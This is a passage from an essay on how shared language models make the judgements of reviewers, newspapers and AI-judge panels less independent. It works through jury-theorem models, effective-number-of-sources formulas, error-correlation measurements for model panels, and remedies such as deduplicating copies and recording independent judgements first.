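Dietrich and List therefore assume that the truth affects the votes only through the evidence the jurors see. The evidence is misleading if even an ideal observer would draw the wrong conclusion from it, for example because the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. They also assume that each juror is more likely than not to reach the ideal observer's conclusion, and that the votes are independent given the evidence.

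Let q be the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and M the probability that the majority reaches the ideal observer's conclusion. The majority is then right with probability

qM + (1 − q)(1 − M)

The second term covers majorities that misread misleading evidence and so are right by accident. As the jury grows, M approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches q. Suppose that q is 0.9 and that each juror interprets the evidence correctly 70 percent of the time. A single juror is then right 66 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). The table compares such juries with juries of equally accurate people who each have separate evidence:

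| Jurors | Majority right, separate evidence | Majority right, same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 73.2% | 72.7% |
| 11 | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 90.0% |
| Limit for very large juries | 100% | 90% |

In earlier models, where some jurors followed opinion leaders, dependence usually slowed the approach to certainty but did not prevent it. Shared evidence lowers the level of certainty a jury can approach. In this example, if guilt and innocence are equally likely before the trial, even a unanimous jury of ten million could not raise the probability of guilt above 90 percent, so a court that required 95 percent could never convict.

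Peer reviewers are in a similar position even without chatbots, because they all read the same paper. If its authors invented their data skilfully, a hundred careful reviewers may accept it. A shared model can add another step between the evidence and the judgement. Suppose the reviewers read only a model's summary, which points to the same conclusion as the paper 95 percent of the time. The limit then falls from 90 to 86 percent (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05).

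*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) extends these results from yes-or-no questions to quantities and grades. Its example is an agricultural fair where about 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. If people guess independently, and each has less than a 50% chance of guessing too high and less than a 50% chance of guessing too low, the median becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

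They then allow for common causes, such as discussion or shared evidence, that sometimes mislead everyone. As long as people are competent more often than they are misled, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their reliability typically stays below a limit short of certainty. A shared language model would be such a cause. Its users can still improve on one another's judgement, for example by correcting misreadings of its output, but adding users cannot correct an error in the output that misleads them all.

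### Whether the sources agree because the model is right

Users of a shared model may agree because the model is right, and its accuracy can be a good reason to believe what they report. If the model is right 99 percent of the time and everyone repeats its answers, a reader should be 99 percent confident in an answer after the first report. Further reports of the same answer add nothing to that confidence.

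Accurate sources often agree without depending on each other, so only shared mistakes can show whether agreement comes from accuracy or dependence. A journal could measure shared mistakes by taking a set of sound papers and removing a detail, such as the description of the control group, from half of them. Two reviewers with access to a model would then assess each paper, and the journal would count how often a given reviewer, and how often both, complained about the control group in each half. If a complaint from one reviewer is four times as common in the papers with the flaw, and complaints from both are 16 times as common, the second reviewer adds as much evidence as the first. If complaints from both are also only four times as common, the second reviewer adds no evidence, however accurate the model is.

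### Followers who copy and followers who check

In 2001 the philosopher Goldman used the same comparison to ask how much a layperson should learn when a second expert agrees with the first. One of his examples is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Let H be the claim, X the first expert's statement that H is true, and Y the second expert's. The two statements together multiply the odds of H by

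[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

where P(Y | X and H) is the probability that the second expert agrees if the first has made the statement and it is true. The first fraction is the value of the first expert's word, and the second is what the other expert adds. A blind follower agrees whether H is true or false, so the second fraction is 1/1 and the follower adds nothing.

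This holds even if the follower sometimes disagrees with the guru. Someone who agrees 80 percent of the time, whether or not the claim is true, has a fraction of 0.8/0.8, which is also 1. Occasional disagreement therefore doesn't prove that a follower is independent. But Goldman accepts that a follower adds evidence if he is more likely to agree when the claim is true, for example because he looks for objections to the guru's reasons and finds that they fail.

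Consider how this applies to reviewers who ask a model for a paper's weaknesses. Take the earlier example of a flaw that is as likely to be present as absent, and let the model report it with the same probabilities, 80 percent if it is there and 20 percent if it is not. A first reviewer who passes on the model's whole list gives odds of 4 to 1. The table shows what a matching criticism from a second reviewer adds:

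| What the second reviewer does | Reports a real flaw that the model listed | Reports a false one that the model listed | Odds after both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the model's whole list | 100% | 100% | 4 to 1 |
| Drops a fifth of the list at random | 80% | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| Checks the list and catches half of the mistakes | 100% | 50% | 8 to 1 |
| Does the same, but also drops a fifth of the real flaws | 80% | 50% | 6.4 to 1 |
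| Reads the paper without a model and is as accurate as the model | 80% | 20% | 16 to 1 |

Checking thus recovers part of the lost evidence. If each reviewer independently catches half of the mistakes, the odds return to 16 to 1. But the more convincing false criticisms may fool both reviewers. If both catch exactly the same half, the odds are only 8 to 1.

Checking the model's list also doesn't catch the flaws that the model misses. Two reviewers who only filter that list will both miss a real flaw at least 20 percent of the time, while two independent reviewers of the same accuracy will both miss it only 4 percent of the time. An editor should therefore be especially careful about concluding that a paper is sound because two assisted reviewers reported no flaws.

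### Whether an uncritical follower can add anything

In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects the principle that wholly dependent opinions never add evidence. Alves and Posselt explain his argument in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* with the example of a weather forecaster. If sensible people who know a forecaster's record rely on her forecasts, their agreement is a reason to trust her, because people can be good judges of forecasters even if they know little about the weather. By the same reasoning, if a respected statistician submits a model's criticisms without checking them, the editor learns that the statistician trusts the model for this work.

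Barnett's *Belief Dependence* sets out a 2013 argument by Jennifer Lackey. In her view, when people rely on a source but assess its reliability and watch for reasons to doubt it, their agreement adds support. She accepts that people who repeat it uncritically add none, but attributes this to their irrationality rather than to their dependence.

Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational. Millions of people have learned to tell a chicken's sex from its strut. The method is right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies it. These people have good evidence for the method and may never have met. When they all judge a chicken to be male, the probability that it is male is 90 percent, the same as if only one of them had judged it. In Barnett's view, an opinion is completely dependent on another if someone who knew the first could have predicted the second with certainty.

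The chicken case closely resembles two agencies that consult the same model without contacting each other. Each may have good reason to trust the model, but their matching reports can still be worth no more than one report. Real models give varying answers, so nobody could predict the second report with certainty, but that alone doesn't make it useful. Barnett imagines a student who copies a classmate's answer unless a die shows six, in which case the student writes the opposite. The student's answers are unpredictable, but someone who has the classmate's answers learns nothing more about the problem from them.

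Barnett also has a convincing answer to cases like Coady's. The added evidence comes from the follower's favourable assessment of the source. That assessment would count just as much if the follower had been ill and never given an opinion. An editor who already knows that the statistician trusts the model therefore learns nothing more from the copied review. Even a favourable assessment may be weak evidence, because people often choose a chatbot for its price or because their employer provides it.

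All three philosophers can accept that a reviewer adds evidence by testing each criticism against the paper. The amount depends on how often reviewers reject false criticisms and how often they reject true ones. A conference could measure both by giving reviewers a model-generated list of criticisms, some deliberately false, and recording which ones they keep.

### Whether institutions were already dependent

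Institutions were never fully independent, so it could be a mistake to blame language models for dependence that already existed. Goldman notes that even experts in the same field very often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same third person or group.

How much this matters depends on how dependent the sources already were. Suppose two sources are each as accurate as the model in the table above, but the second sometimes copies the first and otherwise judges for itself. If copying rises from 0 to 10 percent of cases, the odds from two matching reports fall from 16 to 1 to about 11.7 to 1. If it rises from 80 to 90 percent, they fall only from 4.6 to 1 to 4.3 to 1. The objection is therefore strong for two newspapers that already took most of their health stories from the same releases. It is weaker for peer reviewers, who worked separately and seldom raised the same problems.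 A shared model can also connect institutions that previously had no common source.

To test the objection, researchers could collect factual errors in news stories from 2019 and 2026 and count how often a second newspaper made the same error. They would need to exclude errors that came from a common press release or news agency. If the remaining errors were shared no more often in 2026 than in 2019, the objection would hold for newspapers. A rise would show that some new source of dependence had appeared, though researchers would still have to trace it to a language model.

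### Whether the model only polished the language

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a general definition of a report that adds nothing. Let Θ (theta) be the truth, R the reports received so far and Z a new report. The new report is redundant if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

where I measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knows R. Bara calls such a report an "epistemic Sybil", after attacks in which one participant in a computer network pretends to be many. The definition depends on what the reader already has. The student with the die adds nothing once the classmate's answer is known, but the classmate's answer would still add something to the student's.

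Under this definition, if two reviewers find a flaw on their own and a model only corrects their English, the edited reviews provide as much evidence as the drafts did. But Bara points out that a model asked only to paraphrase may also correct the text or add to it using what it learned in training. These changes could improve each review but also introduce the same mistake into both.

Even rare additions can matter. Suppose that two independent reviewers have the same 80 and 20 percent rates as before, and that in 5 percent of papers the model adds the criticism to both reviews whether or not it is true. The probability that both reviews contain it is then

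if the flaw exists: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.64 = 0.658

if it does not: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.088

The odds fall from 16 to 1 to about 7.5 to 1. Two independent reviewers rarely make the same false criticism, so a few shared additions are enough to more than double the number of false matches.

Gusev's finding that polishing hardly changes how much criticisms overlap suggests that such additions are uncommon when the model is told to keep the reviewer's points. Looser requests are more of a concern, because Saha and colleagues found that they could produce new criticisms. Comparing the final reviews with drafts that reviewers saved before using any model would show whether the model added criticisms or only polished the reviewers' own.

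### Identical reports that justify different conclusions

Without drafts or other records, a reader has only the reports. Suppose that in each of two towns, two local newspapers publish the same sentence saying that a factory will close. Each newspaper is right about such matters 70 percent of the time. Before reading them, a reader thinks the factory is as likely to close as not.

In the first town, the reporters spoke to different managers and made their mistakes independently. Both would report a closure 49 percent of the time if it were true (0.7 × 0.7) and 9 percent of the time if it were false (0.3 × 0.3). The probability of closure is therefore

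0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845

In the second town, both reporters took their answer from the same chatbot, so the second article was bound to match the first. The probability is only 0.700. The four articles are identical, but the reader should be more confident in the two from the first town.

Bara uses these probabilities to illustrate a general proof. A rule that uses only the reports and their accuracy must give the same answer in both towns, so it is wrong in at least one of them. The best compromise is about 0.772, which is off by 0.072 in each town. A better detector of similar wording would not help, because the wording does not differ between the towns.

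The proof does not make the reader helpless, because outside information about how often sources share a model can improve the estimate. If half of all such pairs of newspapers rely on the same chatbot answer, the probability of closure after two matching reports is

(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.49) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.58) = 0.753

where 0.58 is how often independent newspapers agree. If only 1 percent of pairs share an answer, the result is 0.842. Estimates of common-model use are therefore valuable even when nobody can trace an individual article. They give the right level of confidence on average, though still not in each town.

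Bara also tested software that groups reports by the similarity of their explanations and counts each group as one source. The average number of groups changed by 1.425 when only the style of the explanations changed, but by only 0.040 when the actual number of sources went from one to four. The small second effect is unsurprising, because Bara had replaced the models' explanations with templates that contained no information about the sources. The experiment shows that style can make such software miscount sources, but not how often the software fails on ordinary text.

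### Thirty-two reports from one memo

Treating dependent reports as independent can make a reader far too confident. Bara measured this effect by having a small language model read memos about the revenue of 300 fictional companies. Each memo gave one figure directly and two others as a percentage or a growth rate, and the model had to work out the total. The memos' figures also differed from the companies' true revenue by a random amount. The model read the same memo up to 32 times, and a simple statistical method combined its answers as if each came from a separate source.

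For each company, the method produced a 95 percent interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95 percent of the time. The share of intervals that did contain it, called coverage, was 94.0 percent with one report per company but 26.3 percent with 32 reports from the same memo.

The reason is that the intervals shrank while the errors grew. Judging by the variances Bara gives, for companies whose revenue averaged 500, the interval extended about 129 on either side of the estimate with one report and about 30 with 32 reports. The typical error rose from about 63 to 84. The method starts from the average of 500 and lets a single report move the estimate only part of the way. With 32 reports, the average hardly affects the estimate, which therefore includes almost all of the error the reports share.

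Accounting for the common memo improved coverage, which stayed between 0.850 and 0.940 for any number of reports. Coverage still fell short because the model tended to make similar mistakes each time it read the same memo. When Bara also accounted for these similar mistakes, using measurements from other companies, coverage was between 0.940 and 0.953.

A further comparison shows that the shared memo, rather than the number of reports, caused the low coverage. The simple method's coverage was 0.400 with 16 reports from one memo, but 0.927 with 16 reports from 16 separate memos about the same company. In the second case, the method that kept track of the sources had the same coverage. Bara used one small model and invented memos, so the exact drop in coverage would not carry over to newspapers or peer reviews. Readers of those are also unlikely to treat 32 similar reports as 32 separate findings,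 but they could make the same mistake on a smaller scale with two or three.

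## Estimating how many independent judgements remain

Bara's 32 reports from one memo carried far less information than reports from 32 separate memos would have. If we know how strongly the errors of several sources are correlated, a short formula gives the number of independent sources that would be equally informative. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

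### From a correlation to a number of sources

Suppose that k analysts estimate what a rule will cost. Their errors average zero and have the same variance σ² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two analysts have correlation r. The variance of the average of their estimates then contains k terms of σ², one for each analyst, and k(k − 1) terms of rσ², one for each analyst paired with each other analyst:

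variance = (kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²) / k² = σ²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With n independent analysts, the variance would be σ²/n. The effective number of independent sources is the n that makes the two variances equal:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0, all k sources count in full, and if r is 1, they count as one. For any r above 0, n approaches 1/r as k grows. With r = 0.25, the upper limit is four, and four sources count as 2.3, twelve as 3.2 and a hundred as 3.9.

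The formula assumes that the sources are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the reader gives each source equal weight. If the correlations differ, their average still gives the right n for equal weights, but a reader could do better by giving less weight to the sources that most resemble each other. For yes-or-no judgements, the error is 1 if a source is wrong and 0 if it is right, and n describes the variance of the share of wrong votes, not the probability that the majority is right.

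### Why the calculation needs known answers

The formula uses the correlation between errors, not between reports, because accurate sources agree even when they are independent. Calculating r requires knowing, for a large number of cases, which reports are wrong. Peer review seldom provides this information because nobody has a complete list of a paper's flaws, and newspapers correct only the errors that somebody notices.

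Too little disagreement can suggest that advisers depend on each other, even when nobody knows the correct answers. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time would split with at least two on each side in about 61 percent of cases. A real panel that splits much less often may lack independence, but it may also be answering easy questions. The calculation also needs the advisers' accuracy, and measuring that requires known answers.

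### Panels of language models

Researchers have therefore measured r on test questions, mostly with language models as the judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the majority answer from 100 people as correct. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two chatbot responses. Their main panel had five small open models with two prompts each, and another had three leading models from different companies. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon (2026), in *SynthAVE*, used seven models with three prompts each to check claims about products against the product descriptions.

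| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families, Kohli | 9 | 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.6 |
| Five open models with two prompts each, Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.206 | 3.51 | 4.9 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok, Hossain and colleagues | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Seven models with three prompts each, Scarinci and colleagues | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

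Kohli's models were wrong on 32 percent of the questions on average. Two independent models with that error rate would both be wrong on 11 percent of questions, but a correlation of 0.391 between their errors raises this to 19 percent. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

Larger panels hardly increase the number of independent judgements. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, put questions from the same collection to 32 models and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They also show that the number depends on what the panel is for. Between 2.3 and 3.75 randomly drawn human answers would match the full spread of human opinion as well as the 32 models did.

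Differences in question difficulty, which Jo and colleagues warned about, also lower the effective number. Kohli estimated a human figure by drawing ten answers per question at random from the 100 collected. These ten simulated people are equivalent to only 5.8 independent ones, solely because some questions are harder or more ambiguous than others. That implies a correlation of about 0.08 between their errors, so nine of them would be equivalent to 5.5. The nine models' 2.18 should therefore be compared with 5.5, not 9.

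A panel can be useful even if it contains few independent judgements. Scarinci and colleagues' full panel scored 95.2 percent, compared with 92.1 percent for its best member. Kohli's panel of nine models gained almost nothing, as it was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. Unanimous answers also differed in reliability. An expert found no mistakes in 100 cases where all 21 of Amazon's judges agreed, but when Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Amazon's judges could usually find the answer in the product descriptions, whereas people often disagree about Kohli's sentences.

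The average correlation can also fall when a panel becomes less reliable, so the effective number, n, can be misleading on its own. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key so that judges who shared a bias toward whichever response came in a certain position were more often wrong together. The majority became less reliable, but the average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

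### Why different models fail together

Mixing models from different companies can make their errors less correlated, but the size of the benefit varies. Scarinci and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.53 between the errors of one model given different prompts, and 0.34 between models from different families. In Kohli's panel the gap was smaller, at about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues predicted that one model's answers to two prompts would share more errors than two different models' answers. On their main dataset, the same-model answers shared slightly fewer. The prediction held on another dataset, but the ten judges were still equivalent to only 3.36 independent ones.

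More accurate models tend to share more of their remaining errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this among hundreds of models, and reports that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) found a similar pattern among copies of one model inferring a teammate's intentions or habits in cooperative tasks. GPT-5.4-mini misread 32 percent of teammates and Claude Opus 5.5 only 11 percent, but the chance that three copies all misread the same teammate was 16 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and still 9 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. If the copies' errors had been independent, those chances would have been 3.4 and 0.15 percent.

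Spiro suggests three causes, which his data cannot separate: companies train their models on much of the same public text, adjust them with similar human feedback, and build them on similar designs. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of the feedback explanation by training three small models further on preference data. The average correlation fell by 0.021, so this training alone did not reproduce the strong dependence among leading models, but it lasted only 100 steps.

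Strong models' errors may also be correlated because only the hardest questions are left for them to get wrong. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the weaker models' errors, and the leading models' correlation stayed at 0.47. This is some evidence against this explanation, but not decisive, because the questions that are hard for a small model may not be the ones that are hard for a large one.

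Language models sometimes make errors that other models do not. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' translations of Buddhist texts from Pali and found 150 passages in which at least one model made a major error. In 132 of them, only one model did. But the study judged only translations that an automatic measure had flagged as unusual, so if another model made the same mistake in a translation that wasn't flagged, that mistake would not have been counted.

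### Four reviewers, two of whom use a model

All of these panels consist of models alone, whereas an editor has people who may or may not have consulted one. As an invented illustration, suppose that four reviewers are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.1. They count as

4 / (1 + 3 × 0.1) = 3.08

independent reviewers. Now suppose that two of them rely on the same model, which raises the correlation between their errors to 0.4. Four reviewers form six pairs, so the average correlation becomes (5 × 0.1 + 0.4) / 6 = 0.15, and the four count as

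4 / (1 + 3 × 0.15) = 2.76

The editor has lost about a third of a reviewer. Knowing which two used the model would help very little, because even the best choice of weights raises the number only to 2.80. The loss grows faster as more reviewers use the model, since each new user forms a dependent pair with every existing one:

| Reviewers who rely on the model | Pairs with a correlation of 0.4 | Effective number |
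|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 3.08 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.76 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.82 |

As with copying, a shared model reduces the number of independent judgements by less if the sources already depended on each other. If the four reviewers' errors already had a correlation of 0.3, the top of the range Spiro cites for human forecasters, the reviewers would count as 2.11 independent judgements without a model. Raising one pair's correlation to 0.4 would lower that only to 2.05.

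To replace these invented figures, an editor would need three numbers that nobody has measured: the correlation between the errors of reviewers who work without a model, the correlation between the errors of reviewers who consult the same model, and the share of reviewer pairs who consult the same model. The model panels don't provide the second number, because a reviewer may reject some of a model's mistakes or add others. Gusev's overlap figures don't provide it either, because they count shared criticisms without establishing which are wrong. A journal could measure both correlations by running the experiment with deliberately flawed papers and randomly assigning access to a model.

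Spiro comes closest to measuring how far people adopt a model's errors. He took 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release and checked whether the crowd's forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts. They had, but mostly because the crowd's later forecasts and the models' forecasts were both closer to the truth. After he adjusted for that, the crowd had moved 2.3 percent of the distance to the models, with an uncertainty range of −2.7 to 7.3 percent. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it found. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts.

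### How people and models count repeated reports

Even a reader who knows that several reports share a source may not discount them enough. In experiments, Enke and Zimmermann (2019, *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*) found that many people count the common part of overlapping reports more than once. On a scale where 0 means correcting fully for the overlap and 1 means treating the reports as independent, the median participant scored 0.68.

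Suppose one newspaper estimates that a factory closure will eliminate 100 jobs, two others repeat its figure, and a fourth independently estimates 200. The two separate estimates average 150, while the figures in the four articles average 125. A reader with a score of 0.68 would estimate 133.

The mistake seems to come from difficulty more than carelessness. The median score was still 0.65 when Enke and Zimmermann roughly doubled what participants could earn, but it was 0.00 when they simplified the task. Newspaper readers face a harder task than the participants did, because articles rarely explain where their information overlaps.

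People who consult a model can also double count what they already knew. If the model's reasons overlap with their own, its agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the overlap is large, a more capable model can make someone who ignores the overlap less accurate. Distrusting the model can offset this. The paper estimates that 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with a model's help gave its information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The data could not show clearly how far they allowed for the overlap.

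Some models count copies as confirmations too, which matters when an institution uses one to summarise the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, backed by one news report or by three identical reports from different outlets. The share that each model accepted was:

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they come from one source |
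|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

For the two Gemini models, the rise from one report to three copies could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to respond strongly to the note, but it overreacted. Three copies from one source are worth as much as one report, so it should have accepted about 64 percent of the claims, as it did with one report. With the note, it rejected all of them, including true claims about invented people. It apparently treated the note as a warning and did not count sources. All four models are small or well behind the current ones, which may do better.

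Removing the copies before the model saw them worked more reliably than labelling them. In a simulated stream of news, Metales and colleagues showed each model only one report from every group of detected copies. The models' acceptance rate for copied lies fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while their acceptance rate for true claims fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

The method depends on finding the copies. Metales and colleagues looked for them by matching five-word sequences, as the software that groups public comments does. In 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT, this matching linked 18.9 percent to a near-copy at another outlet. It caught 92 percent of lightly edited reprints. When three models each rewrote 200 articles, it caught none of the rewrites.

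Rewriting an article usually changes its wording more than its names and numbers. Metales and colleagues therefore also measured what share of the names, dates, figures and quotations in a later article were missing from an earlier one, and treated a low share as a sign of copying. This method caught 91 percent of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught only 17 percent of pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own. It would also miss articles that two newspapers wrote separately from one chatbot's answer to the same question, because neither article derives from the other.

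### What each remedy changes

Recording sources and model use lets readers avoid counting copies as confirmations, though the errors remain as correlated as before. Disclosing the model's name is not enough to show who influenced whom. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) points out that a public record of two people's final judgements can hide whether one copied the other or both made the same mistake independently. Recording each person's first judgement and when they saw any advice distinguishes these cases. For example, if both reviewers' notes contained the same false criticism before they opened a chatbot, the chatbot did not cause the match.

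Using different models lowers the correlation, though perhaps not by much. With the Amazon figures, two reports from one model with different prompts count as 2/1.53, or 1.31 independent reports, and two reports from different models count as 2/1.34, or 1.49. Two people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 would count as 1.82. The figures for models apply to reviewers who pass on a model's verdict unchanged.

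Mixing strong and weak models can further increase the number of independent judgements. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83. But the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 percent, and GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3 percent. An institution that picks models purely for variety may therefore get more independent but worse advice. Careful selection can avoid this trade-off. Li and colleagues replaced at most two strong but redundant models in small panels with lower-ranked ones, which increased a measure of diversity by 25 to 56 percent and slightly improved accuracy.

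If people give their judgements before seeing a model's, the model cannot influence them. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. They used more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

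To achieve this gain, the procedure needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did 11.9 points worse, because the second person often made the same mistake, while people who received wrong advice usually stuck to their own correct answer. It still came out ahead overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time, and in those cases the procedure did 10.4 points better. If those two differences stayed the same, the procedure would lose its advantage with an AI that was right less than about 53 percent of the time.

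*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that people who never confer still tend to rely on similar information, so even separate judgements are not fully independent. A reviewer who judges before consulting a model also misses knowledge that the model could have supplied. A journal could keep both the separate judgements and the model's knowledge by having reviewers submit a list of problems, then consult a model and submit any additions separately. The editor could treat matches between the first lists as the reviewers' own findings and give less weight to matches between the additions. This would work only if reviewers did not use a chatbot before writing the first list, and the ICML survey suggests that many would.
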